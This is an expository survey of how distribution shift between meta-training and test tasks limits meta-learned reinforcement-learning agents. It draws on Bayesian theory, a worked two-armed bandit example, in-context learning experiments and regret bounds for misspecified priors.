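# How distribution shift between meta-training and test tasks limits meta-learned reinforcement-learning agents

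## Meta-learned agents, task distributions and what counts as a shift

Meta-reinforcement learning aims to produce agents that learn new tasks quickly. It builds on ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that acts) tries things out in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually shifts its behaviour toward whatever earns more. This process works but is slow. An agent that has to find one unknown point on a circle may need hundreds of thousands of interactions if it starts from nothing, while an agent that has practised on many such points can manage within a handful of attempts. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023), which gives this example, also identifies two drawbacks: meta-learning takes far more data up front, and it fits the learning procedure to the training tasks, which may make the procedure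 less useful on other tasks. The second drawback matters whenever the tasks an agent meets after training differ from the ones it practised on.

### Tasks and the two loops

Formally, a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards, and a horizon T, the number of steps in one episode. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode's return is its discounted sum of rewards, and ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return in a single MDP.

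In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) rewarded a simulated two-dimensional cheetah for running at a target speed g. Each value of g is one task, and they drew g uniformly between 0.0 and 2.0. At each of the 200 steps in an episode, the reward was −|v − g|, where v is the current speed, so a perfect run scores zero. The agent does not see g and has to work it out from the rewards. Suppose it runs at 0.5 and receives −1.0. The target must be 1.5 or −0.5, and an agent that has only met targets between 0 and 2 can ignore the negative one and speed up straight away. Shortcuts like this help meta-learned agents adapt quickly, but this one would be a mistake if a later task required the cheetah to run backwards.

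Meta-learning wraps one learning process inside another. The inner loop works within a single task and turns the experience gathered so far into a better policy. The outer loop runs across tasks: it draws a task from a distribution p_train, lets the inner loop run for a trial of H episodes, measures how well that went, and adjusts the meta-parameters θ that govern the inner loop. This phase is meta-training. In meta-testing the outer loop stops, and the agent faces tasks from a distribution p_test, which may or may not be the same as p_train. In a simplified form of the objective that Beck and colleagues give, the outer loop maximises

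$$J_{\text{meta}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p_{\text{train}}} \sum_{h=K}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}\,[\, G_h \mid M, f_\theta \,]$$

Here M is a task, f_θ is the inner loop, G_h is the return of episode h (counting from zero), and K is the first episode whose return counts. With K = 0, every episode counts, so the agent has to explore and perform at the same time. With a larger K, the early episodes don't count, so the agent can take risks in them as long as it ends up with a good policy. For any K, the score is an average over p_train, so a task outside that distribution, such as a target speed of 3.0, doesn't affect it.

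### What the agent carries into a new task

In a memory-based agent, the weights stay fixed at test time and all the adaptation happens in memory. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) puts the whole inner loop into a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal state at every step. The network receives observations, actions, rewards and a flag for the end of an episode, and it keeps its state from one episode to the next within a task. A slow, general-purpose reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the weights so that the network can learn each task quickly through changes in its activations. Other memory-based agents, such as PEARL and VariBAD, compress the history into an explicit summary of the likely task. This training aims at the Bayes-optimal agent, the one with the highest expected reward when tasks come from p_train.

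Gradient-based agents keep changing their weights. MAML, which Finn and colleagues introduced alongside the cheetah tasks, meta-learns only the initial weights θ. On a new task, the agent collects some episodes and takes an ordinary policy-gradient step, θ′ = θ + α∇J(θ), where J is the expected return on that task and α is the step size. The outer loop chooses θ to give a high return *after* the step. With 20 episodes per step, the cheetah performed well after two or three steps. Because the inner loop is a standard algorithm, it can keep improving on tasks unlike any in training, so people credit MAML with consistency, the property of finding the best solution to any task given enough data.

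Methods that learn an update rule carry over even less from meta-training. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a system in which a neural network replaces the hand-written loss function. The network takes an agent's predictions and rewards and computes the loss that trains the agent. The outer loop uses experience from a large population of agents, each in its own environment. Only the rule is kept after meta-training, and a new agent uses it to learn from scratch, often over thousands of episodes.

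An RL² agent starts a new task with a policy, a way of exploring and built-in expectations, whereas a learned update rule starts with no behaviour, so they probably fail in different ways. Comparisons between them must also account for the number of episodes each is given, because recovering on an unfamiliar task after thousands of episodes is not equivalent to adapting in three, as RL² is meant to do.

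### What "a new task" can mean

In the mildest sense of shift, the test task is an unseen draw from p_train. For example, the cheetah has trained on speeds between 0 and 2 and now has to run at 1.37, which was not among its training speeds. This is an in-distribution task, the only kind the textbook problem covers. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, specifies in its problem statement that training and test tasks come from the same distribution. Its easiest test uses 50 random positions of objects and goals for meta-training and 50 held-out positions for meta-testing, all within one kind of task. An agent can fail even here, for instance by memorising the training positions, but that would be ordinary overfitting.

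A task can also be out of distribution because a parameter that varied in training takes a value outside the training range, such as a target speed of 3.0, or in a gap within that range. If the training speeds left a gap between 0.8 and 1.2, a target of 1.0 would be out of distribution but have training speeds on both sides. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that results for such in-between cheetah speeds were close to the in-distribution results, and that the difference was larger when the test tasks required extrapolation.

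Tasks can also differ in kind, which Yu and colleagues call non-parametric variation. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based on Self-Supervised Task Representation Learning* (2023) contrasts running at a given speed with running to a given place. The body is the same, but no choice of target speed turns one task into the other. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, reaching for a puck in different spots is parametric variation, while the difference between reaching for a puck and opening a window is non-parametric. They single out the running-speed tasks as far too narrow a training set to expect an agent to learn entirely new behaviour from it.

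The line between an out-of-range parameter and a different kind of task is less sharp than these terms suggest, because it depends partly on how the designer chose to describe the tasks. An agent has no access to that description. Running backwards can be written as g = −1.0, but it probably takes a different gait from running forwards. Any two reward functions can also be joined with a mixing weight, which can then be called a parameter. Conversely, Yu and colleagues point out that closing a drawer and pushing a block can look like nearly the same task for some positions of the drawer and the block.

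### Changed odds and missing tasks

A test distribution can differ from p_train without containing any unfamiliar tasks. If the cheetah trains on speeds spread evenly from 0 to 2 and is tested only on speeds between 1.5 and 2, every test task lies within the support of p_train, the set of tasks to which it gives non-zero probability (or non-zero density, for a continuous quantity like speed). Only the probabilities of the tasks have changed, which is called reweighting. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2025) treats one form of reweighting, training on a broad collection of tasks and testing on a narrow part of it, as a separate setting. If the test speeds are instead spread evenly from 0 to 3, a third of them fall outside the support, and these are out-of-distribution tasks in the strict sense.

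The distinction between reweighting the training tasks and leaving their support is exact, but it can mislead in practice. In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) analyse an agent that must find hidden goals, where p_train puts probability 1 − β on one region and spreads the remaining β over everywhere else. For any β above zero, every goal is in the support. But if β is one in a million, meta-training may never draw any of the rare goals, and the agent has almost no incentive to look for them. A test distribution that favours those goals would count as reweighting, yet it could reduce performance about as much as a departure from the support.

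Ajay and colleagues also show that performance can drop abruptly when the region of possible goals grows only a little. Their walking robot quickly finds any target in the training region, but its exploration fails when the target lies just outside it. The agent never encounters the reward, so it has nothing to adapt to. They therefore divide a meta-learned agent into two mechanisms, one that finds informative experience and one that uses it, and a shift can disable either.

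### Which parts of a task can shift

Finn and colleagues allow any part of the MDP to vary between tasks, so any part can shift between training and testing. Most experiments change the reward, as with the cheetah's target. Changes in dynamics, such as a heavier leg or a more slippery floor, are the next most common. The starting state can also differ. Liu separates these three differences in a bound on the divergence between two environments. The bound counts the difference in starting states once, but multiplies the largest differences in transitions and rewards by roughly the length of the episode. This fits intuition, since a bad start happens once while a slippery floor affects every step.

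The format of observations and actions usually stays the same across tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, note that tasks from one distribution conventionally share an observation space and a horizon, though the theory doesn't require it. The reason is largely practical, since a network with a fixed number of inputs cannot handle a task that supplies more of them. Meta-World gives every task the same 39 observation numbers and sets the unused ones to zero. Learned update rules are less constrained by the format because they work on predictions and rewards and leave the raw observations to the agent they train. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL performed well in environments with radically different observations and actions from those used to discover it.

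Shifts in episode length get less attention. A memory-based agent trained on trials of two short episodes but tested on trials of twenty long ones has to maintain its internal state over many more steps, which meta-training did not prepare it to do.

The last item is other agents. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) concerns a DiscoRL rule that was discovered in single-agent environments and then has to train an agent alongside a teammate that is also learning. As each learner improves, it changes the other's problem, so no fixed MDP describes the situation, and it doesn't fit any of the senses of "new task" well.

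### The claim of 2018

Gupta, Finn and colleagues (2018) gave a standard formulation of the idea that an agent's training tasks limit what it can learn quickly. In *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, they wrote that meta-learning methods generalise best to tasks from the same distribution as the meta-training tasks, just as supervised learners do best on test points from their training distribution. They concluded that "meta-reinforcement learning offloads the design burden from algorithm design to task design", though the paper's introduction makes the more careful claim that it offloads *some* of the burden.

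For the first half, they cite Finn and Levine's *Meta-Learning and Universality* (2017), whose out-of-distribution tests involve no reinforcement learning. The learners trained on sine curves with amplitudes of up to 5 and were tested on amplitudes of up to 10. They also classified handwritten characters that the experimenters had sheared or rescaled. MAML did better on these tests than two competing methods that take in the whole training set as input, although all three had done about equally well within the training distribution. This is decent evidence that the method affects how much a shift hurts performance, but it is rather thin support for a general statement about reinforcement learning.

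Read strictly, the first half of the claim is a comparison, and a drop in reward alone does not establish it. A cheetah that must run at 4.0 faces a harder physical problem than one that must run at 1.0, so any learner might score lower there. The fair measure is regret, the reward lost relative to the best possible behaviour. Comparing the agent with a second one is better still. Researchers could meta-train one agent on speeds from 0 to 2 and another on speeds from 2 to 4, then test both on the upper range. If the claim is right, the second agent should learn faster. It would count against the claim if the first agent learned just as fast, and count more heavily if an agent trained on a quite different distribution learned faster than the matched one.

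Success on unfamiliar tasks would not refute the claim that a meta-learned agent is best on its training distribution, because the agent could still do well elsewhere. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh and colleagues trained an earlier learned update rule solely on toy environments and found that it worked on Atari video games to a non-trivial degree. This shows that meta-learning can be useful far outside the training support, but a rule trained on Atari games might have done better on them. The claim also doesn't imply negative transfer, in which meta-training leaves an agent worse off than starting from scratch. That is a stronger claim and needs a from-scratch baseline to support it.

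An agent can depend heavily on its training distribution even if that distribution is easy to specify; the cheetah's needs only two numbers. Specifying the distribution becomes a burden when it has to be broad. For Meta-World, Yu and colleagues had to build 50 tasks and give each a shaped reward with a similar structure and a common scale from 0 to 10, since differing reward scales can hide what tasks have in common. Learned update rules face the same burden. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, points out that the released DiscoRL rule came from 103 human-designed games, and tries 16 randomly generated environments instead. Whether a rule learned this way could become competitive is still an open question.

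Two kinds of result would weaken the claim that meta-learning moves design effort from the algorithm to the training tasks. The first is an experiment in which performance depends heavily on the algorithm and little on the training tasks. Gupta and colleagues concede that the choice of meta-learning algorithm matters a great deal, and Beck and colleagues say that human effort goes into deciding which parts of the algorithm to leave open to learning, as well as into the training environments. The second is an automatic source of tasks that works as well as careful design, which would remove the effort instead of moving it. Gupta and colleagues sought such a source, but their results with a simulated cheetah are mixed. The cheetah did worse after meta-training on a slightly different hand-made set of speed tasks than after training on tasks that an exploration algorithm had generated without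 human guidance. Yet the generated tasks did not closely match the test tasks either.

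## Theory: why training ties the agent to its task distribution

There is a mathematical reason to expect memory-based agents to perform best on tasks from p_train. Meta-training scores an agent by its average return over those tasks. An agent achieves the highest possible average by reasoning with Bayes' rule, using p_train as its prior (the probability it gives each task before any evidence). *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets out this argument, first for prediction and then for agents that act. The argument doesn't cover gradient-based agents.

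### How an average over tasks leads to Bayes' rule

Prediction is the simpler case. Suppose a bag holds coins with different biases. Each round of training uses one coin from the bag, and a recurrent network outputs a probability of heads before every flip. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the side that came up. The network's input doesn't identify the coin, and its memory starts each round in the same blank state.

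Write M for the coin, x for a whole sequence of flips, and π(x) for the probability the network gives to that sequence. The expected loss is

$$\sum_M p_{\text{train}}(M) \sum_x P(x \mid M)\,[-\log \pi(x)] = -\sum_x P(x)\log \pi(x), \qquad P(x)=\sum_M p_{\text{train}}(M)\,P(x\mid M)$$

The individual coins have dropped out of the right-hand side, leaving only P(x), the average probability of each sequence over the whole bag. That expression is a cross-entropy, which reaches its minimum when π equals P. This may look like a recipe for bland, averaged forecasts. But a predictor with the right probabilities for whole sequences must also have the right probability for each next flip given the flips before it, and for P that means

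$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_M p(M \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid M, x_{<t})$$

where p(M | x_{<t}) is the posterior, the prior updated on the flips so far. If every bias is equally common in the bag, the best forecast after three heads in a row is 4/5.

Among training rounds that open with three heads, most use coins biased towards heads, and the different biases occur in exactly the proportions that Bayes' rule gives. A network that learns to predict the next flip across those rounds therefore learns the Bayesian forecast, without having Bayes' rule programmed into it or explicitly computing a posterior.

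An agent that acts also influences its own data. Let h_t be its history after t steps, made up of actions a and outcomes x (observations and rewards). Its posterior over tasks is

$$p(M \mid h_t) \propto p_{\text{train}}(M)\prod_{k=1}^{t} P(x_k \mid M, h_{k-1}, a_k)$$

The probabilities of the agent's own actions cancel, because it chose them without knowing M. To maximise its average return, the agent must take, after every history, the action with the highest value of

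$$Q(h_t,a)=\sum_M p(M\mid h_t)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_{t+1}+\max_{a'}Q(h_{t+1},a')\,\big|\,M,h_t,a\,\big]$$

with Q = 0 once the trial is over. An agent that does this is Bayes-optimal. The second term inside the brackets includes rewards that become available only because of what the action reveals, so the agent explores whenever exploring pays. In an example from Hoppmann and Scholz, a driver on a track of unknown slipperiness first brakes a few times to test the surface, which costs time in the first episode.

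The prior p_train(M) ties the agent to its training distribution because it multiplies everything else in the posterior. A task with a prior probability of one in a million can still become the most probable if the evidence favours it strongly enough, but a task with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes. Ortega and colleagues explicitly assume that the true task is among those in the prior. They also assume that training finds the best possible solution, which they call a very strong assumption.

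The ideal agent's behaviour on an excluded task depends on whether any training task could have produced the same experience. If the cheetah that trained on target speeds between 0 and 2 is given a target of 3.0 and runs at 2.0, it receives a reward of −1.0, which fits a target of 1.0 or 3.0. Its prior excludes 3.0, so it slows to 1.0 and receives −2.0. No target between 0 and 2 fits both rewards, so Bayes' rule becomes zero divided by zero and the ideal agent's next action is undefined. A real network will still act, but histories that never occur in training add nothing to the average that the outer loop maximises. Its behaviour after such a history therefore depends on how it happens to generalise, and could be sensible or disastrous.

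When rewards are noisy, however, training tasks can produce almost any experience, so the theory gives a definite prediction, though it can be a bad one.

### A bandit that matches no training task

A two-armed bandit is a task in which the agent repeatedly pulls arm A or arm B, and each arm gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability. Suppose that half of the training bandits have reward probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) for A and B, and the other half have (0.1, 0.9). At test time, the agent meets a bandit with probabilities of (0.6, 0.9). B is the better arm, but A gives a reward much more often than the worse arm did in training.

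The ideal agent considers only the two training bandits. A reward from A is nine times as likely if A is the good arm as if B is, so it multiplies the odds in favour of A by 9. A failure on B does the same, while a failure on A or a reward from B divides the odds by 9. Let k be the number of multiplications minus the number of divisions. Both arms are equally informative, so the agent has no reason to pull an arm just to learn more. It pulls A when k is positive, B when k is negative, and either one when k is zero.

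On the training bandits, k moves in the correct direction with probability 0.9 whichever arm the agent pulls, so the agent is certain to end up on the better arm.

On the test bandit, k follows a random walk whose odds differ on each side of zero. While the agent pulls A, k rises with probability 0.6 and falls with probability 0.4. While it pulls B, k falls further with probability 0.9 and rises with probability 0.1. If a walk steps away from zero with probability p > 1/2, its chance r of ever returning to zero from one step out satisfies r = (1 − p) + pr², and the relevant solution is r = (1 − p)/p. This chance is 2/3 on A's side and 1/9 on B's side.

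Now suppose the agent pulls A at every tie. From k = 0, three things can happen:

- It moves to A's side and never returns, with probability 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2.
- It moves to B's side and never returns, with probability 0.4 × 8/9 ≈ 0.356.
- It comes back to a tie, with probability 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/9 ≈ 0.444, and everything starts again.

The probability that the agent settles permanently on A, the worse arm, is therefore 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.356) = 0.36. In those runs, its average reward per pull is then 0.3 lower than with arm B, and also lower than the 0.75 it would get by picking arms at random.

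The agent also becomes more certain as it gathers data. On arm A, k rises by 0.2 per pull on average, so after 100 pulls with 60 rewards the odds in favour of A are 9²⁰ to 1, or about 10¹⁹. Yet an arm with a 90% reward probability would produce exactly 60 rewards in 100 pulls with a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁵. The agent favours this poor explanation because Bayes' rule compares only the explanations in the prior, and the only alternative there fits even worse.

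A little extra exploration wouldn't fix this. If the agent were forced to pull B one time in ten, k would still drift upwards on A's side, and the drift reverses only when B's share of pulls passes one in five. Thompson sampling, which Ortega and colleagues also show how to meta-learn, draws a task from the posterior and acts as if it were the true one, but it still settles on A in about 16% of runs. A much simpler learner that kept a running average for each arm and tried both now and then would find B.

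The rule for ties greatly affects how the agent does on the unfamiliar task. An agent that flips a fair coin at each tie settles on A in about 17% of runs, and one that always pulls B at a tie does so in 4%. All three versions are Bayes-optimal on the training bandits and score the same there, so meta-training does not select for the one that will do nine times better on the unfamiliar task.

If the prior included the test bandit with a probability of even one in a million, the ideal agent would eventually switch to B. Each pull of A would multiply the odds in favour of the test bandit by about 1.37 on average, so the switch would come after roughly 45 pulls. However, a real training run might never draw such a rare task, as with Ajay and colleagues' rare goals.

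Some other unfamiliar bandits do no harm. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an early paper on memory-based agents, tested agents on bandits whose arms had linked payoffs, so that a good arm implied a bad one. The easiest training distribution used the same two bandits as here, and agents trained on it performed well on a much wider range of linked bandits. The calculation above explains why. If one arm pays with probability p and the other with 1 − p, evidence from either arm pushes k towards the better one, whether or not p appeared in training. The bandit that pays (0.6, 0.9) breaks this link, which harms the agent more than the unfamiliar value 0.6 does.

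### How closely trained networks match the ideal

The bandit agent above is a calculation, and a trained network might behave differently. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on tasks simple enough to have exact solutions. In ten tasks, a network had to predict the next item in a random sequence, such as a coin flip or a draw from a bell curve with an unknown centre. The other four were two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The networks were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network with a gated memory, and the bandit agents trained for 100 million steps.

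After training, the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the exact solution across ten training runs per task, each evaluated on 500 episodes. For the bandits, Mikulik and colleagues compared rewards instead of actions, because several policies can be equally good. Runs that started from different random weights behaved differently at first but converged on the same Bayes-optimal behaviour.

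Two systems can behave alike and still compute different things, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the LSTM and the ideal agent. They trained a small network to translate one agent's states into the other's, and checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. Translating the LSTM's states into the ideal agent's worked well, but the reverse sometimes gave a poor match. They attribute this to LSTMs storing more than they need. An ideal coin predictor tracks only the numbers of heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in the same state, while they may leave an LSTM in different states.

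This is good evidence about where training leads on small problems when it runs to completion. Mikulik and colleagues say that in more complex cases the network may be unable to implement the best policy, or training may never find it. They also didn't test a change of task. The only departure from training conditions was that some episodes ran for 30 steps instead of 20, which the agents handled. One of their bandit distributions drew each arm's payoff uniformly between 0 and 1, so a bandit paying (0.6, 0.9) would have been in-distribution for those agents.

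On harder tasks, trained networks can fall short of the optimum that the theory predicts, even without any shift. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, ran the same kind of comparison on six classes of task, and RL² earned close to the optimal reward on most of them. One exception was a bandit with eleven arms. Of the ten ordinary arms, one gives a reward of 5 and the rest give 1. The eleventh gives a small reward whose exact size reveals the best arm. RL² learned to pull the informative arm first but did not use the information consistently. It also fell short on the hardest version of the Tiger task, in which the agent can give up some reward to listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one, and the tiger can move. An agent with an added module for predicting the next observation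 and reward came close to optimal on both tasks.

Kuo and colleagues also tested a small shift. They trained agents on the moving-tiger task with 70% listening accuracy and tested them at 80%. The agent with the prediction module scored −15.9, which is near-optimal, even though 80% accuracy was outside its training support. RL² scored −25.6, but it had already been the weaker agent on the training version, so the shift probably explains only part of the difference. An agent that underestimates its listening accuracy listens a little longer than it needs to and still opens the right door. Giving the test task a prior probability of zero therefore doesn't have to lower the score much. The loss depends on how far the mistaken belief changes the best action.

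### When new evidence is enough and when the weights must change

A memory-based agent can adapt only through its context, the experience it has taken in so far. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) asked when context alone can make a trained predictor optimal for a target task. They considered placing a prefix before the real data, which an ideal Bayesian predictor treats as additional evidence. If the target is a single task with a prior probability above zero, a suitable prefix of sufficient length can always concentrate the posterior on that task.

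Prefixes can fail when the target is a mixture of tasks. Suppose a predictor has trained on coins with biases drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the target is a coin that is equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. Both biases are in the training support, so the target only reweights the training tasks. But a posterior that starts from a uniform prior never has more than one peak, whatever flips the prefix contains, so it can't match the target's two. After eight heads in ten flips, the best predictor for the target assigns heads a probability of 0.80, while a predictor with a uniform prior assigns 0.75.

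Prefixes can also fail when the target is substantially novel, meaning that it requires behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the training mixture. Genewein and colleagues wouldn't count a particular coin bias as substantially novel just because it never came up during training on coins with uniformly random biases. They concede that it may be hard to say what counts as substantially novel for the largest models, because nobody knows their training distribution explicitly.

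Genewein and colleagues first trained LSTMs and transformers (networks that process a sequence by letting each position draw on the earlier ones) on flips of uniformly random coins. They then tried to adapt the networks to a single coin with a 20% chance of heads, and separately to the two-coin mixture. They searched every possible prefix of six flips, and also optimised "soft" prefixes, which are arbitrary vectors that no real coin could produce. On the single coin, a soft prefix reached optimal performance, but the best sequence of real flips did not. Six flips are too few, since with one head among them the ideal forecast is 0.25 rather than 0.2.

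On the two-coin mixture, no prefix reached optimal performance, even at length 25. Retraining all the weights did, as did LoRA, a less resource-intensive method that adds a small trainable correction to the transformer's weights, but both methods permanently change the original predictor. These experiments test only the mixture case, so the claim about substantially novel tasks rests on the theory and on related findings by others.

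The limits also depend on the prior. If the training bag had contained only the two coins, balanced evidence would leave both possibilities open. Genewein and colleagues show that an idealised predictor with a prior over all computable processes could in principle adapt to any of them, although the prefix might have to be extremely long. This is one way to understand the idea that meta-learning moves the design effort into the training tasks, since a broader prior reduces the need for new weights.

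A reinforcement-learning agent has the further problem that it must produce its own context. In the bandit with reward probabilities (0.6, 0.9), the best policy is to pull B, which the agent already learned to do in half of its training. Three rewards from B at the start would set k to −3, and the chance of ever returning to a tie would then be 1 in 729. So a helpful prefix exists even though the task has zero prior probability, but an agent that has settled on A will never generate it.

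### Where real networks depart from Bayes

The most detailed evidence comes from research on in-context learning, in which a network with fixed weights picks up a task from examples in its input. Recent theory supports the Bayesian account, within limits. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split a network's error into two parts: its distance from the Bayes-optimal predictor and an uncertainty about the task that no predictor could remove. For a simplified transformer, they showed that a shift in the inputs adds a penalty only to the first part, in proportion to the size of the shift. Their theory assumes that test tasks come from the same mixture as the training tasks, so it doesn't address tasks from outside that mixture.

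Other guarantees also cover only tasks within the prior's support. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that the posterior concentrates on the true task as examples accumulate, provided that the task's prior probability is above zero. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) describes a result by Ma and colleagues that allows the test distribution to differ from the prior by up to a certain χ² distance. This distance is infinite if the test distribution includes any task that the prior excludes, so the result covers only moderate reweighting of tasks within the support.

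Experiments have found networks that do better than the ideal agent on tasks outside that agent's prior. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) trained transformers on a fixed list of regression tasks. With a short list, the network behaved like a Bayesian predictor whose prior contained only the listed tasks, and failed on new ones. With a long list (more than about 2,900 tasks in one set of experiments), it stopped matching that predictor and also solved new tasks. It had learned something closer to the distribution the list came from than to the list. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same change from memorising to generalising across several settings.

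Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, went further and removed a whole region of tasks from training. Each task was a linear function of ten inputs, represented by a direction in ten-dimensional space. The training directions all lay within a set angle of a central one, while the test directions included nearly opposite ones. The Bayes-optimal estimator for the training tasks can never give an estimate outside the training region. Transformers trained on angles of up to about 120° did well only inside that region, but those trained on wider angles did about equally well in every direction. Goddard and colleagues point out that these transformers could beat the Bayes-optimal estimator outside the training region only because they had not learned to match it.

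A 120° region contains about 94% of all directions in ten dimensions, so the threshold is less impressive than it sounds. But training within 45°, which covers less than 1% of directions, already gave some success on tasks outside that region. With few examples, the narrowly trained networks also beat ordinary least squares on tasks from their own region, because they had a strong prior that was correct there.

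Departures from Bayesian behavior do not always help. Goddard and colleagues list earlier experiments in which transformers failed when the inputs shifted, when the rule linking inputs to outputs changed, or when the test tasks were orthogonal to all the training tasks. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applies a test to large language models that doesn't require knowing the prior. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after seeing more data. The models violated this condition, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian's would.

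*Learning Source Structure* (2026) compares networks numerically with the Bayes-optimal predictor rather than assuming they have learned it. This seems the right way to use the predictor for meta-learned agents too. The theory describes what training pushes an agent towards and identifies p_train as the source of the agent's expectations, but it doesn't determine how a particular network will behave on a task that p_train excludes.

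The encouraging results from in-context learning may also not carry over fully to reinforcement learning. In the regression experiments, the network receives its examples regardless of its predictions. A bandit agent sees arm B's rewards only if it pulls arm B, so even a network that could extrapolate correctly from those rewards might never collect them.

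## Theory: how much a mismatch can cost

The (0.6, 0.9) bandit is an extreme case because the training distribution gives it zero probability. Often only some of the test tasks are unfamiliar, or familiar tasks appear at different frequencies than in training. Several theoretical results bound how much such a partial mismatch can reduce performance, given the distance between the training and test distributions.

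### A limit for Thompson sampling

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare two agents that face the same bandit tasks. Both use Thompson sampling, with a new draw from the posterior before each pull. One agent's prior is the true distribution of test tasks, and the other's is wrong. Their expected total rewards differ by at most

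$$2 \cdot H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV} \cdot B$$

Here H is the horizon, the number of pulls the agent gets on one task. B is the reward range, the largest possible difference between the average rewards of the best and worst arms. TV is the total-variation distance between the two priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of tasks and ranges from 0 to 1. If 5% of test tasks come from outside the training support, TV is at least 0.05.

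If H = 20 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then B = 1 and no agent can earn more than 20. At a TV of 0.01, the bound allows a loss of up to 8, which is a lot for two distributions that share 99% of their probability. At a TV of 0.025, the limit reaches 20, the most an agent can lose, so the bound is uninformative from there upwards.

The bound grows with the square of H because H enters the proof twice. At any given pull, the wrong prior changes the agent's choice with a probability of at most 2 × TV on average, so over H pulls the two agents' histories diverge with a probability of at most 2 × H × TV. In the example with a TV of 0.01, that is 40%. After diverging, the agent with the wrong prior can lose up to B on each of H pulls, or 20 in total, so its expected loss is at most 40% of 20, or 8.

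For Thompson sampling, the H² in the bound cannot be removed in general. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which the loss comes within a factor of about four of the bound. Each task has many ordinary arms and one special arm. One ordinary arm gives a reward of almost 1, and the others give almost nothing. With a small probability ε, the special arm gives a reward of 1 and is the best arm. Otherwise its reward is close to 0, but the exact amount identifies the good ordinary arm.

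An agent with the right prior pulls the special arm with probability ε at each step, guessing that it is the best, and usually learns from the pull which arm is good. The wrong prior differs only in ruling out that the special arm is the best, so an agent with that prior never pulls it and has to guess among the ordinary arms. Finding the good arm at step h gains about H − h in reward, and summing ε(H − h) over all steps gives a gap of about εH²/2 between the two agents.

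Simchowitz and colleagues call this construction contrived, and it exploits a weakness of Thompson sampling, which never pulls an arm just for information. Their experiment shows this weakness with 20 arms and 16 possible tasks, four of which have 90% of the probability. Four arms reveal the task but never give much reward. Thompson sampling ignored them even with the true prior. An algorithm that looks one step ahead pulled them first, even with a uniform prior, whose TV distance from the true prior is 0.65. With the true prior, the one-step algorithm collected much more reward than any of the Thompson-sampling agents. In this experiment, the choice of algorithm mattered at least as much as the prior.

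A Bayes-optimal agent would also pull the special arm first under either prior, so the mismatch would lower its score very little. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (Rimon, Tamar and Adler, 2022) proves that an agent that is Bayes-optimal under a wrong prior loses at most 4 × H × TV × B. In the example, this limit is 0.8 instead of 8. The proof uses the fact that when the task distribution changes, the average score of any fixed policy changes by at most an amount proportional to H × TV. Since the agent's policy is the best one for its own prior, it can fall behind the best policy for the true distribution by at most twice that amount. This limit is more relevant to memory-based agents because their training aims at Bayes-optimal behaviour, though a trained network may fall short of it.

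### When more evidence helps

Over a long horizon, evidence can outweigh a mistaken prior if the prior gives the true task enough probability. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) reports that long-run regret grew at the same rate in tests with bell-shaped priors of different means and spreads. However, these priors give some probability to every value, so the tests don't cover a prior that rules out the true task.

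*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) notes that the standard guarantees depend on diffuse priors like these, and that Thompson sampling can under-explore the best action if the prior gives that action too low a probability of being best. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example with safe arms whose average reward is 1/2 and risky arms whose average reward may be 3/4. If the prior gives each risky arm a probability of only 1/T² of being good, where T is the number of pulls, the agent will probably never try one. If a good risky arm exists and the agent never tries it, the agent loses an average of 1/4 per pull, however long it plays.

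*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2025) also found a lasting loss in simulations. The agent's belief moved away from the true parameter towards "pseudo-true" ones, and its average regret stayed constant. The bandit agent that settles on the worse arm with growing confidence fails in the same way.

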